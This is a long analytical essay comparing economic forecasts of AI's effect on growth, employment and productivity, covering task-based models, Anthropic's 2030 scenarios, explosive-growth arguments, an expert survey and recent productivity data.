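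A policy tied to the group's central date would have needed rewriting several times within a year, though it is sensible to change a forecast when the evidence changes, and the group had said it would revise in both directions. The main cause of the November revision was one report whose best evidence is secret. An official who read Cotra, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project that week would have found three warnings about very fast progress, all responding to that report.

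### Direction and dates

Sarma and colleagues find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They argue that the shift is stronger evidence because independent methods agree on it. The methods are less independent than they look, because researchers, traders and modellers all saw ChatGPT at the same time, and many of them now watch METR's graph. A change in forecast dates is also not evidence by itself, since I. J. Good kept moving his date later and that didn't make human-level AI impossible.

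AI's progress since then is better evidence for the direction. AI succeeded in mathematics decades before researchers expected. METR's original trend, extended from March 2025, gave a horizon of nearly seven hours by the end of 2026, and the actual figure was about six times that. At seven months per doubling, AI would not have managed week-long tasks until the middle of 2028. People who extended the trend correctly predicted that the horizon would keep growing but, like most forecasters in 2022, underestimated the speed.

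The forecasts of human-level AI have no such record yet. If high-level machine intelligence arrived in 2035 instead of the survey's 2047, that would not prove the researchers badly calibrated, because they gave earlier dates a substantial probability. *AI 2027* is easier to test. If leading companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, its central claim will have been wrong, though that would be little evidence about what will happen by 2030. The CBO will probably publish another ten-year baseline before the accuracy of these forecasts is known.

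## Economic models that turn AI capability into growth

Two economists can agree that AI will do a year's programming work by 2029 and still disagree about how much that will add to output. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares 14 forecasts published since March 2023. Their estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points.

Disagreement about today's AI explains little of that gap. Anton Korinek, an economist who now works at Anthropic, has co-written one scenario in which the economy grows 18% a year and another in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The scenarios differ in how much work AI takes over, how quickly, and whether the remaining work holds back the rest of the economy.

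### The task formula

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, made the lowest of these forecasts. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses one multiplication:

TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 1% of the economy's costs and AI makes it 20% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources. Adding up such savings across all tasks gives the total. (Economists know this rule as Hulten's theorem. It is exact only for small changes.)

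In the first version of his model, published in 2024, Acemoglu assumed that about 20% of tasks were exposed to AI and expected firms to find 23% of those profitable to automate within ten years, so AI would affect 4.6% of all tasks. It would cut the labour cost of these tasks by 27%, and since labour is a little over half of their total cost, the overall saving would be about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or roughly 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early experiments had tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. Cunningham reports that allowing for harder tasks brought the ten-year gain below 0.53%.

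Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other numbers into the same formula in 2024, and MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two versions side by side. Aghion and Bunel take 60% of tasks as exposed, half of those as profitable to automate, a 40% saving in labour costs and a labour share of 57%:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

That is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. Each of their inputs is at most about three times Acemoglu's, but the result is ten times as large because the differences multiply. On a logarithmic scale, the share of exposed tasks accounts for nearly half of the gap, and the share worth automating accounts for another third.

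Aghion and Bunel also estimated growth without the formula, by comparing AI with earlier technologies. If AI raises productivity as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it would add 1.3 percentage points to annual growth. If it resembles the American digital boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, it would add 0.8. These estimates are probably biased upward, since both comparisons are with technologies that turned out to matter a great deal.

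The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used inputs between the two. It treated about 40% of GDP as exposed, kept the 23% figure, and assumed labour cost savings would grow from 25% to 40% over several decades. It estimates that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades, because a firm can switch to a cheaper method only once. The CBO's allowance of 0.1 points a year is similar in size.

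### Inputs that date from 2023

Two of Acemoglu's inputs are in effect capability forecasts. The 20% comes from ratings published in 2023 of which tasks language models could help with, and the 27% comes from experiments with the AI tools of that time. Using them for a ten-year estimate amounts to predicting that AI in the 2030s will be good at the same things as AI in 2023, and to about the same degree. The 23% mixes capability with cost and adoption, because it comes from a 2024 study of where it would be cost-effective to replace human vision with computer vision. Only the labour share has little to do with what AI can do.

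Progress since then should raise both capability inputs. Suppose AI can now help with 50% of tasks and saves 40% of the labour cost on each, but firms still automate only 23% of what they could. The ten-year gain then rises from Acemoglu's 0.66% to about 2.5%, or a quarter of a point a year, which is still well short of Aghion and Bunel's figure. The rest of the gap depends on how widely firms use AI, which is hard to infer from benchmark scores.

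Acemoglu's forecast can now be compared with rough measurements. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimate that by mid-2026 AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks and that workers or firms used it for about 10% of the work within those tasks, so AI was used in about 1.4% of all work. With the productivity gains they assume for that date, the formula gives a TFP gain of roughly 0.25% to 0.4% since 2024, already more than a third of Acemoglu's ten-year total. Both inputs are uncertain, because the 14% is based on use of Anthropic's Claude and the 10% is a judgement based on surveys of how many firms use AI at all.

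The third input, how much AI raises productivity on the tasks people use it for, is no more certain than the first two. Field trials and data from leading firms suggest a gain of 35% to 57%, while an estimate based on conversations with Claude implies that people work about five times as fast.

Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks has held up better than his numbers. According to AI Frontiers, he calls a task easy if success is simple to measure and the link between the steps and success is simple, and hard if it depends on context, like diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers. Korinek treats difficulty as a continuum and expects AI to keep mastering harder tasks. Even the Riemann hypothesis was partly easy by Acemoglu's first criterion, because a computer can check a proof. AI has advanced very far on work that a computer can check, and much less on work that people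 have to judge. This is awkward for both economists, because "easy" tasks now include some of the most difficult work people do, but nurses and teachers do little of that work.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues instead that Acemoglu promises to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important channels. His formula does count only cheaper ways of making things, so it would miss a new drug that AI discovers. The Penn Wharton estimate also leaves out new products and better quality. Acemoglu states this limit openly, so the mistake lies mostly with readers who take 0.66% as a forecast of everything AI will do.

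### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026 Korinek and colleagues published scenarios for the American economy up to the start of 2030, through an institute that belongs to Anthropic. They begin with the same formula and add capital, wages and unemployment:

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
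| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* compares its modest scenario to the internet and describes its substantial scenario as bigger than the internet or the railways. GDP rises by more than total factor productivity (TFP) because an automated task needs computers in place of a worker, so the country builds more capital. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would be without AI.

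In the extreme scenario, AI adds 13.4 points to GDP growth in the final year, about 200 times Acemoglu's yearly figure of 0.07. Roughly a factor of 30 comes from larger inputs over a shorter period, a factor of three from quoting the fastest year instead of the average, and a factor of two from counting GDP instead of TFP. A minister given both figures is therefore comparing estimates that partly measure different things.

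In the extreme scenario, income also shifts from wages to profits, which would limit the gain in tax revenue. GDP is a third larger than without AI, but total labour income is only 0.5% higher, and nearly all of the gain goes to owners of capital. Average pay in office and professional jobs is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, while pay in other jobs, such as construction, is 34% higher.

These results depend heavily on how readily investors supply more capital when returns rise. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different values for this input, keeping AI's abilities the same. The average wage ends up 9% lower than without AI when capital is scarce, and 30% higher when investors supply any amount at the usual return.

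### When machines can make more machines

Some forecasts go well beyond the extreme scenario. Dario Amodei says AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the coming decade could bring growth of "30%/year and beyond". *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30% a year.

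The argument starts from a limit on ordinary growth. If a country doubles its machines but has the same number of workers, each machine gets half as much attention. With capital's share of income at one third, output rises only 26%. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country that doubles its machines has also doubled its workforce, and output doubles. The growth rate of such an economy is:

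growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

Suppose a fully automated economy reinvests 40% of its output, each dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, and 5% of machines wear out each year. Growth is then 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 15% a year, and it never slows. With figures closer to today's, growth is much slower. Korinek and colleagues use $3.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, or 29 cents of output per dollar of capital. At that ratio, an economy that reinvested 20% of its output would grow by less than 1% a year. Full automation removes the shortage of workers, but fast growth also requires machines that are cheap compared with what they produce.

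Trammell and Korinek, in a survey of such models, describe this as capital that can "self-replicate". Growth is faster if capital can also "self-improve", meaning that AI does the research. Using past data on how hard ideas are to find, Korinek and colleagues estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises the stock of ideas by about 27%. If a fully automated economy doubles its machines and spends a fixed share of output on research, output and research both double. The new ideas eventually raise output by another 27%, to about two and a half times its starting level. Because doubling the machines more than doubles output, the growth rate can keep rising.

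Davidson points out that a similar feedback loop sped up growth over the past 10,000 years, as more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. The loop broke when richer people began to have fewer children. AI would restore it, because a company can build more computers whenever it has the money. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules it out. This shows only that explosive growth is possible, and Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a stronger claim.

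The best-known model is GATE, from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks, which surprised the people who built it. Growth above 30% requires automating close to 50–70% of tasks. But GATE assumes that a single planner chooses the best possible investment for the whole world. Under that assumption, spending on AI in 2025 would have been about $25 trillion, which is most of what the United States produces in a year and far more than was actually spent. Cunningham quotes GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying that he doesn't expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

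In Korinek and colleagues' model, automated research contributes almost nothing by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI, because research still needs physical work and new ideas take decades to build on one another. They call this a lower bound, since the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. The model also treats the pace of AI progress as an input, so the faster pace METR found inside Anthropic would appear only as higher numbers in the top rows of the table.

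### The work that AI does not speed up

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes an economy that produces only articles and buildings, where AI makes writing 100 times faster but output only doubles. Suppose the economy has 100 workers, each of whom makes one article or one building a year, and people want exactly one article with every building. Before AI, 50 workers write and 50 build, so the economy produces 50 of each. With AI, one worker can write enough articles for the other 99 to build, and the economy produces 99 of each.

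Now AI lets a writer produce 100 reports a year. One writer is enough, and the other 49 become builders. The economy produces 99 houses and has all the reports it needs, so it is about twice as large. If AI then doubles writing speed again, output rises by only half a percent. Reports now cost a hundredth as much as houses, and their share of spending has fallen from 50% to 1%. The better AI gets at writing, the less writing counts in GDP. (This assumes that writers can learn to build. If they can't, the country still has 50 houses, no growth at all and 49 people out of work.)

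People are usually more flexible than that. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% fall in the price of reports relative to houses leads people to buy about 5% more reports per house. The same AI has very different effects depending on this number:

| Elasticity of substitution | Size of the economy when writing is 100 times faster | Upper limit, however fast writing gets | Reports' share of spending |
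|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one report per house) | 2 times | 2 times | 1% |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 4 times | 9% |
| 1 | 10 times | none | 50% |
| 2 | 50 times | none | 99% |

Two economists who agree about everything AI can do could thus differ 25-fold in their estimates of its effect. The evidence doesn't settle which value is right. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but cite estimates both below and above one.

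The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that farming and manufacturing became far more productive and shrank as a share of the economy, while many services that improved slowly took up more of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this to AI and suggest that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Charles Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) stresses that Jones accepts very rapid progress in AI and still expects modest growth effects in the medium term.

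*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) measures how automation has worked in the United States. On a typical task, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people, so productivity on a task grows faster once a machine takes it over. The tasks still done by people are weak links that hold back overall output. According to a reply to the paper, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), output is therefore only 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might not be visible until after 2100.

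Weak links hold growth back only while they last. If robots in the example also made builders 100 times faster, the economy would be 100 times as large. The dispute is therefore largely about when AI will be able to do the last, hardest tasks. That is another capability forecast, and test scores in mathematics and programming are little help in making it. Weak links also don't rule out a few years of very fast growth. The Anthropic scenarios, which Jones co-wrote, use an elasticity of 0.5 throughout, and growth still reaches 15% in the extreme one.

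### The case for 4% to 5%

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They are nevertheless about as optimistic about the technology as anyone in this debate, and think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening.

They recommend asking how rich people will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in that time has grown 4.7% a year, more than twice the usual American pace. At 15% a year it would be eight times as large. At Aschenbrenner's 30% it would be 51 times as large, so a country that produces $90,000 per person today would produce about $4.6 million. Many people who find "30% growth" plausible would probably hesitate at that figure. But the exercise only checks intuition and isn't evidence about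 AI, since a farmer in 1800 would have found today's incomes just as absurd.

Their main argument is that textbook models can easily produce explosive growth, but only if five things are all true:

- Firms automate work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending a large share of their income on what AI produces, instead of on land, personal care and other things it can't make cheaply.
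- Customers can afford the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively too.

Weak spending on automated goods seems the strongest of the five objections, and it is the same bottleneck as in the houses example. The worry about customers, that workers who lose their jobs will stop buying things, also has some force. Imas considered this old fear in an earlier post, *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*. Imas thought output was unlikely to fall but saw lost demand as a reason to expect growth near the low end of the forecasts. Korinek and colleagues leave this effect out, so their extreme scenario may overstate output.

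The claim that all five must hold is too strong, though. The extreme scenario, which Moll and Imas cite, reaches 15% growth with almost no contribution from faster research, because firms hand over a great deal of office work to AI within a few years. That burst would eventually end, since AI does 30% of all work in the scenario by 2030 and the model allows it to reach at most 62%, the share that office and professional workers do. Three years of double-digit growth is a much weaker claim than fifteen, and Moll and Imas argue more convincingly against the longer boom.

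In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho agree to pay the philosopher William MacAskill and two others $240,000 if American GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Otherwise, MacAskill's side will pay them $60,000. Growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario would be just fast enough for Moll to lose. The bet is fair if the chance of reaching 15% is 20%, so MacAskill's side can take it without thinking explosive growth likely. A win for Moll would do little to support a forecast of 4–5%, because he would win even if growth reached 12%.

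### Using a model without believing it

A model is useful for showing which assumptions a growth forecast depends on. Anyone who expects 15% growth by 2030 for the reasons in the extreme scenario has to believe that AI's share of the economy's work will rise from 1.4% to about 30% in three and a half years, and that AI will more than double productivity on that work. An official can ask a forecaster to defend each of those numbers, which is much easier than challenging the 15% figure on its own.

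But the arithmetic can't show that the inputs are right. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and say that they are not predictions. "These scenarios are not predetermined", Peter McCrory, one of the co-authors, told Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). A finance ministry that averaged the three would get GDP 14% higher by 2030. It would also have given each scenario a one-in-three chance, which nobody had proposed. (The public can't settle the inputs either. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August. About 30% expected AI to save no time at all on a task that suits it, and 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half.)

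Models can also fail because of what they omit. Korinek and colleagues leave out financial crises, catastrophes and rapid progress in robotics, and they stop at 2030 largely because of robotics. In a debate in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a sceptic of explosive growth warned that the further a model is taken from the conditions it was built to explain, the more likely it is that a simplification that seemed harmless will cause errors. Tamay Besiroglu answered that faster growth would fit the historical record, partly because countries catching up with richer ones have often grown at double-digit rates. But those countries were mostly copying technology that already existed elsewhere, and no country at the frontier has sustained such rates beyond a few years of wartime mobilisation. The warning therefore applies most to the highest forecasts, but it also applies to Acemoglu's formula,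 which would be a poor guide if AI's effects turned out to be large.

GDP figures will be slow to show which of the three scenarios is closest, since the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Their inputs, such as AI's share of the economy's work, should diverge sooner. In the modest scenario, that share has to roughly triple to 4% by the start of 2030. In the substantial scenario, it has to reach 12%, almost nine times its mid-2026 level, and a statistics office could tell well before 2030 whether use was growing that fast.

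## What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

Korinek and colleagues gave no probabilities for their scenarios, so a finance ministry can't tell from them how likely 15% growth is. Karger and colleagues surveyed 560 people between October 2025 and February 2026 and asked for probabilities as well as growth rates.

The participants were 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers at American think tanks and similar institutions, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Most results combine the company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts". The organisers found economists through their publications, conference programmes and the staff lists of leading economics departments. They also invited well-known economists, including the Nobel laureates, but only two from this group are in the final sample. Experts earned $100 an hour for a survey that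 took eight hours on average.

Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted finished the survey. It was funded by Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has paid for much of the research on the dangers of advanced AI. But if the funder's concerns had influenced the answers, the forecasts would probably have been more dramatic.

### Three versions of 2030

Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. They then gave the probability that a panel of experts would most often choose each one as the closest match to reality. Their answers were actual probabilities, unlike the answers behind the misreported 23%.

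| By the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | Half of the jobs that take a person a day | Almost all jobs of up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few new solutions | Quick improvements to things like solar cells | Years of work done in days, weeks or months |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels fit to publish after normal editing | Prize-worthy novels, and AI negotiates the contract |
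| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do it as fast as people in any American home | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

Each description combines abilities that may not arrive together. In programming, AI has probably already passed the slow scenario, since METR's time horizon is about a working week, but that doesn't bring a robot plumber much closer. Two people who choose "rapid" may therefore be imagining different abilities, although Karger and colleagues found that most of those who departed from the description assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

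### Fast AI, ordinary growth

Economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress, and the other groups gave between 55% and 62%. Yet the median forecast in every group was that the economy would grow about 2.5% a year up to 2030, barely faster than the 2.4% of the previous five years. (This is still higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts to which Karger and colleagues compare it.)

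Participants also forecast growth under each scenario, assuming it would happen. The economists' medians were 2.0% for slow progress, 2.6% for moderate and 3.3% for rapid. Weighted by the probabilities the economists gave each scenario, these average 2.5%, which matches their overall forecast. Doubling the probability of rapid progress to 28%, with the increase taken from slow progress, would raise the average only to about 2.65%.

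Something close to this happened in February 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel answered a shorter version of the survey. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, but expected 2.5% growth.

The dates explain part of the small effect. The growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, so AI would have to affect the economy on the way there. The forecasts for the late 2040s leave much more time:

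| Group | Growth, all things considered | Growth after rapid progress | Typical 80% range after rapid progress | Labour-force participation in 2050 after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 57.7% |

Under the economists' forecast for rapid AI progress, the economy would be 25% larger in 2050 than under their overall forecast. That would be a lot of extra income, but the growth would not be unprecedented. US growth last averaged more than 3.5% a year over a full decade from 1992 to 2001. No group's median forecast was close to the 30% annual growth in some growth models.

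The range matters at least as much as the median. After five years, growth of 1% a year makes an economy about 5% larger, while 7% makes it about 40% larger. A budget office that used 3.5% as its "rapid AI" case would be picking one point in a range that includes both near-stagnation and a boom.

### Fewer people in the labour force

Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was about 62% when the survey ended, and economists expect it to fall to 58.3% by 2050, or to 55% if AI progress is rapid. The rate was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs.

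An ageing population accounts for part of the fall, so Karger and colleagues compare the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which economists expect participation of 59.2%. The gap of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million "lost jobs". That phrase slightly overstates the finding, because participation also falls when people retire early on gains from their shares, and the question didn't separate these retirees from people who had given up looking for work.

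The economists expected unemployment of 6% after rapid progress, well below Amodei's 10–20%. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so an official who watches only the unemployment rate could miss most of the change these economists predict.

The 55% figure is also sensitive to how the answers were weighted. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the organisers gave extra weight to answers from experienced and North American economists. Without the weights, the median would have been 58% instead of 55%, and the growth forecast 4.0% instead of 3.5%. Only around 60 economists answered each question, so a few heavily weighted people can change the result a lot.

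The median also combines two different views. About a quarter of the economists expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 if AI progress was rapid. Their median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was 46.6%, compared with 58% among the rest. Most of the economists who expect the fastest growth don't expect normal employment to go with it, so a finance ministry that plans for an AI boom should be wary of assuming it will.

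Even so, economists expect a typical household to gain. Their median forecast for inflation-adjusted household income in 2050 is $100,000 if progress is rapid, compared with about $93,000 in their overall forecast. Workers' share of output would fall to 45% instead of 50%, but the economy would be 25% larger, so total pay would still be about 13% higher. The richest tenth of households would gain more, holding 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71% in 2023.

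### What the disagreement is about

Cunningham compared published growth forecasts in 2025 and concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." If that is right, a ministry that wants a better growth forecast should mostly study AI progress; otherwise, it would learn more by studying how firms adopt AI and what happens when they do.

Conditional forecasts show whether economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is or about how it would affect growth. Overall growth forecasts can't show this on their own. Suppose one economist forecasts 3% growth and another forecasts 5%. They might agree that growth would be 6% with rapid AI progress and 2% without it, but the first gives rapid progress a 25% chance and the second gives it 75%. Or they could both give rapid progress a 50% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but the first expects 4% growth with it and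 the second expects 8%. Their overall forecasts are 3% and 5% in both cases.

Karger and colleagues made this comparison across all the economists by splitting up the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For growth up to 2030, the parts were:

| Source of the variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
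| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Economists' disagreement about growth within a given scenario was more than fifty times as large as their disagreement about AI progress. The researchers conclude that economists disagree mostly about the effects of capable AI, and much less about whether it will arrive.

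The method exaggerates this contrast somewhat, because it gives the same gap between overall forecasts twice the weight when economists disagree about the effect of rapid progress rather than its chance. In the example, the two economists' overall forecasts are each 1 point from the mean in both versions. When they disagree about the chance of rapid progress, this contributes a variance of 1. When they disagree about its effect, their forecasts for the rapid scenario are each 2 points from the mean, which gives a variance of 4, or 2 after multiplying by the scenario's 50% chance. Correcting for this would not come close to eliminating a fiftyfold difference, however, and a simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median chance forecast 2.6% growth, and the others 2.2%, but opinions within each half differed by more than this 0.4-point gap.

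It is less clear that the disagreement is about AI's effects. Some of what the study attributes to those effects would exist without AI, since two economists could differ about growth in the same scenario because one expects a trade war or because they disagree about immigration. About two thirds of the 16.1% comes from the slow and moderate scenarios, where AI matters less. AI does add to the disagreement, since the middle half of the forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5% for rapid progress and only from 1.5% to 2.2% for slow progress.

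Cunningham's conclusion may also hold for the much wider range of forecasts he was comparing. Few people at the top of that range took part in the survey, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may leave out the most extreme beliefs about AI progress. If it does, the survey can't show how people with those beliefs disagree with other forecasters.

### After 2030

One superforecaster who took part in the survey was shocked by how little AI impact the others predicted. Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) gives a 49% chance of rapid progress and a median forecast of 32% growth a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make the economy about 260 times as large. That forecast is far outside the survey's consensus, but it points to a weakness in the survey's design.

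The scenarios stop at the end of 2030. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s after either moderate or rapid progress, with the timing differing by a couple of years. Another participant might assume that AI stops improving in 2030. Their growth forecasts for 2050 would be very different in the same scenario because they disagree about what AI will be able to do in 2040, but the study would record this as a disagreement about economics. The finding against Cunningham is therefore much stronger for 2030 than for 2050.

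Capability and adoption also become harder to separate over twenty years. Economists justified their modest forecasts mainly by noting that earlier technologies took decades to spread. They also cited shortages of power and chips, and an ageing population. A hospital may well take ten years to reorganise around AI. But Bayesian Investor argues that AI could also run new companies that compete with existing ones, in which case it would matter less how quickly existing firms adopt AI.

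In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking himself what would happen if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks this might happen and that the effects would be extreme. This is another reason to doubt the modest forecasts, because if a specialist could overlook the question for two years, some respondents probably overlooked it in an eight-hour survey.

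Some of the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario look more like extensions of past trends than attempts to imagine the economy it describes. In that scenario AI surpasses every paralegal and clerical worker, yet economists expected office and professional jobs to keep their present share of the labour force, about a fifth, until 2050. They expected people to use generative AI in only 62% of working hours by then. This is not absurd, since they also expected care and service jobs to grow to 57% of the labour force, and many customers will want a person to look after them.

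Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have encouraged this by displaying past data next to the questions. Participants also saw an earlier expert panel's average answers before judging the scenarios. That panel had expected 47.9% of the votes to go to moderate progress, and the economists then gave it a 47.4% chance. The match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to treat the two results as independent.

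The AI companies' employees might have corrected for this, but only 30 completed the survey after roughly 2,200 invitations. Bayesian Investor suspects that those who saw the least impact from AI were the most willing to take time off work to answer it. Nobody knows whether that is true, and the superforecasters can't settle who is right because their record on AI is poor.

### Retraining, basic income and guaranteed jobs

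Participants also judged six policies. The last two columns give the economists' median estimates, in percentage points, of each policy's effect by 2030 if AI progress is rapid.

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Annual growth | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, with up to $25,000 a year for two years | 71.8% | 78.5% | +0.2 | +1 |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of salary for up to 18 months | 62.3% | 64.0% | 0 | 0 |
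| "Manhattan Project" for AI, about $120 billion a year | 55.8% | 44.6% | +0.2 | 0 |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 47.9% | 0 | −2 |
| Tax on heavy AI electricity use, paid out to consumers | 30.5% | 55.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 57.1% | 0 | +2 |

The policies' predicted effects explain little of the support for them. Economists thought guaranteed jobs would do the most to keep people in the labour force, but liked that policy least. Many wrote that the government would create unproductive work and draw people away from better jobs. The public's growth forecasts were close to the economists', so the gap of more than 40 points between the two groups' support for guaranteed jobs must come mostly from different views of what governments should do and can do well.

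Retraining has broad support, but the 71.8% figure doesn't measure support under rapid AI progress, because Karger and colleagues asked about each policy without specifying a scenario. Some economists doubted that retraining could keep up with fast automation. The economists forecast that labor force participation in 2030 would be 2.2 percentage points lower with rapid progress than with slow progress, and that retraining would restore only 1 point of that difference.

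A policy can help the people who need it a lot and still be too small to show up in national growth, so an estimate of zero effect on growth doesn't make it useless. Karger and colleagues cite research by Hyman, Kovak and Leive on an American programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports. The programme shortened unemployment by almost four months on average, raised each worker's earnings by more than $18,000 in total, and paid for itself.

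Labour force participation is a particularly poor test of a basic income. The predicted fall of 2 percentage points means that more than 5 million people would leave the labour force. That would be a real loss if employers still needed them, but if AI had already taken over their work, the purpose of the policy may be to let them stop looking for jobs.

### What anyone will be able to check

The survey included a few short-term questions, such as what unemployment and inflation would be in March 2026 and how much the economy would grow over the year to the end of 2026. The answers will mostly show who is good at forecasting the business cycle. The main forecasts are for 2030 and 2050, when Karger and colleagues hope to learn whether economists or AI experts were closer.

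Economists forecast 3.5% growth if AI progress is rapid, but they gave rapid progress a 14% chance. Forecasts about rapid progress can be scored only if it happens, so by the economists' own estimate, this one will probably never be tested.

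## What productivity and employment data show so far

CSIS describes a jump in American labour productivity growth from 1.3% a year to 2.4%. The jump had not faded by late 2026, four years after ChatGPT's public release. On 8 December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported 2.4% growth for the latest year, with output up 2.6% and hours worked up 0.2%.

The increase looks smaller against a longer record. The bureau estimates that productivity has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. The estimates also change as more data come in. A month earlier, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, the bureau had given a figure for the same year that was 0.3 points lower, a difference three times what CBO expects AI to add in a year.

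AI probably didn't start the acceleration in productivity growth. In a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, dates it to mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed and while AI investment was still small. Americans changed jobs and founded companies at a high rate during the pandemic, which fits the timing better. Carollo and colleagues also think most of the pickup predates generative AI. AI could still have become a cause later, and Syverson finds this more plausible the longer the fast growth lasts.

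### The same growth with fewer hours

CSIS compared the years since 2022 with 2013 to 2019. Annual growth in labour input was about 1.3 percentage points lower in the later period, while output growth had barely changed. CSIS calculates that the slowdown in labour input accounts for the entire rise in total factor productivity growth, leaving none of it to be explained by technology.

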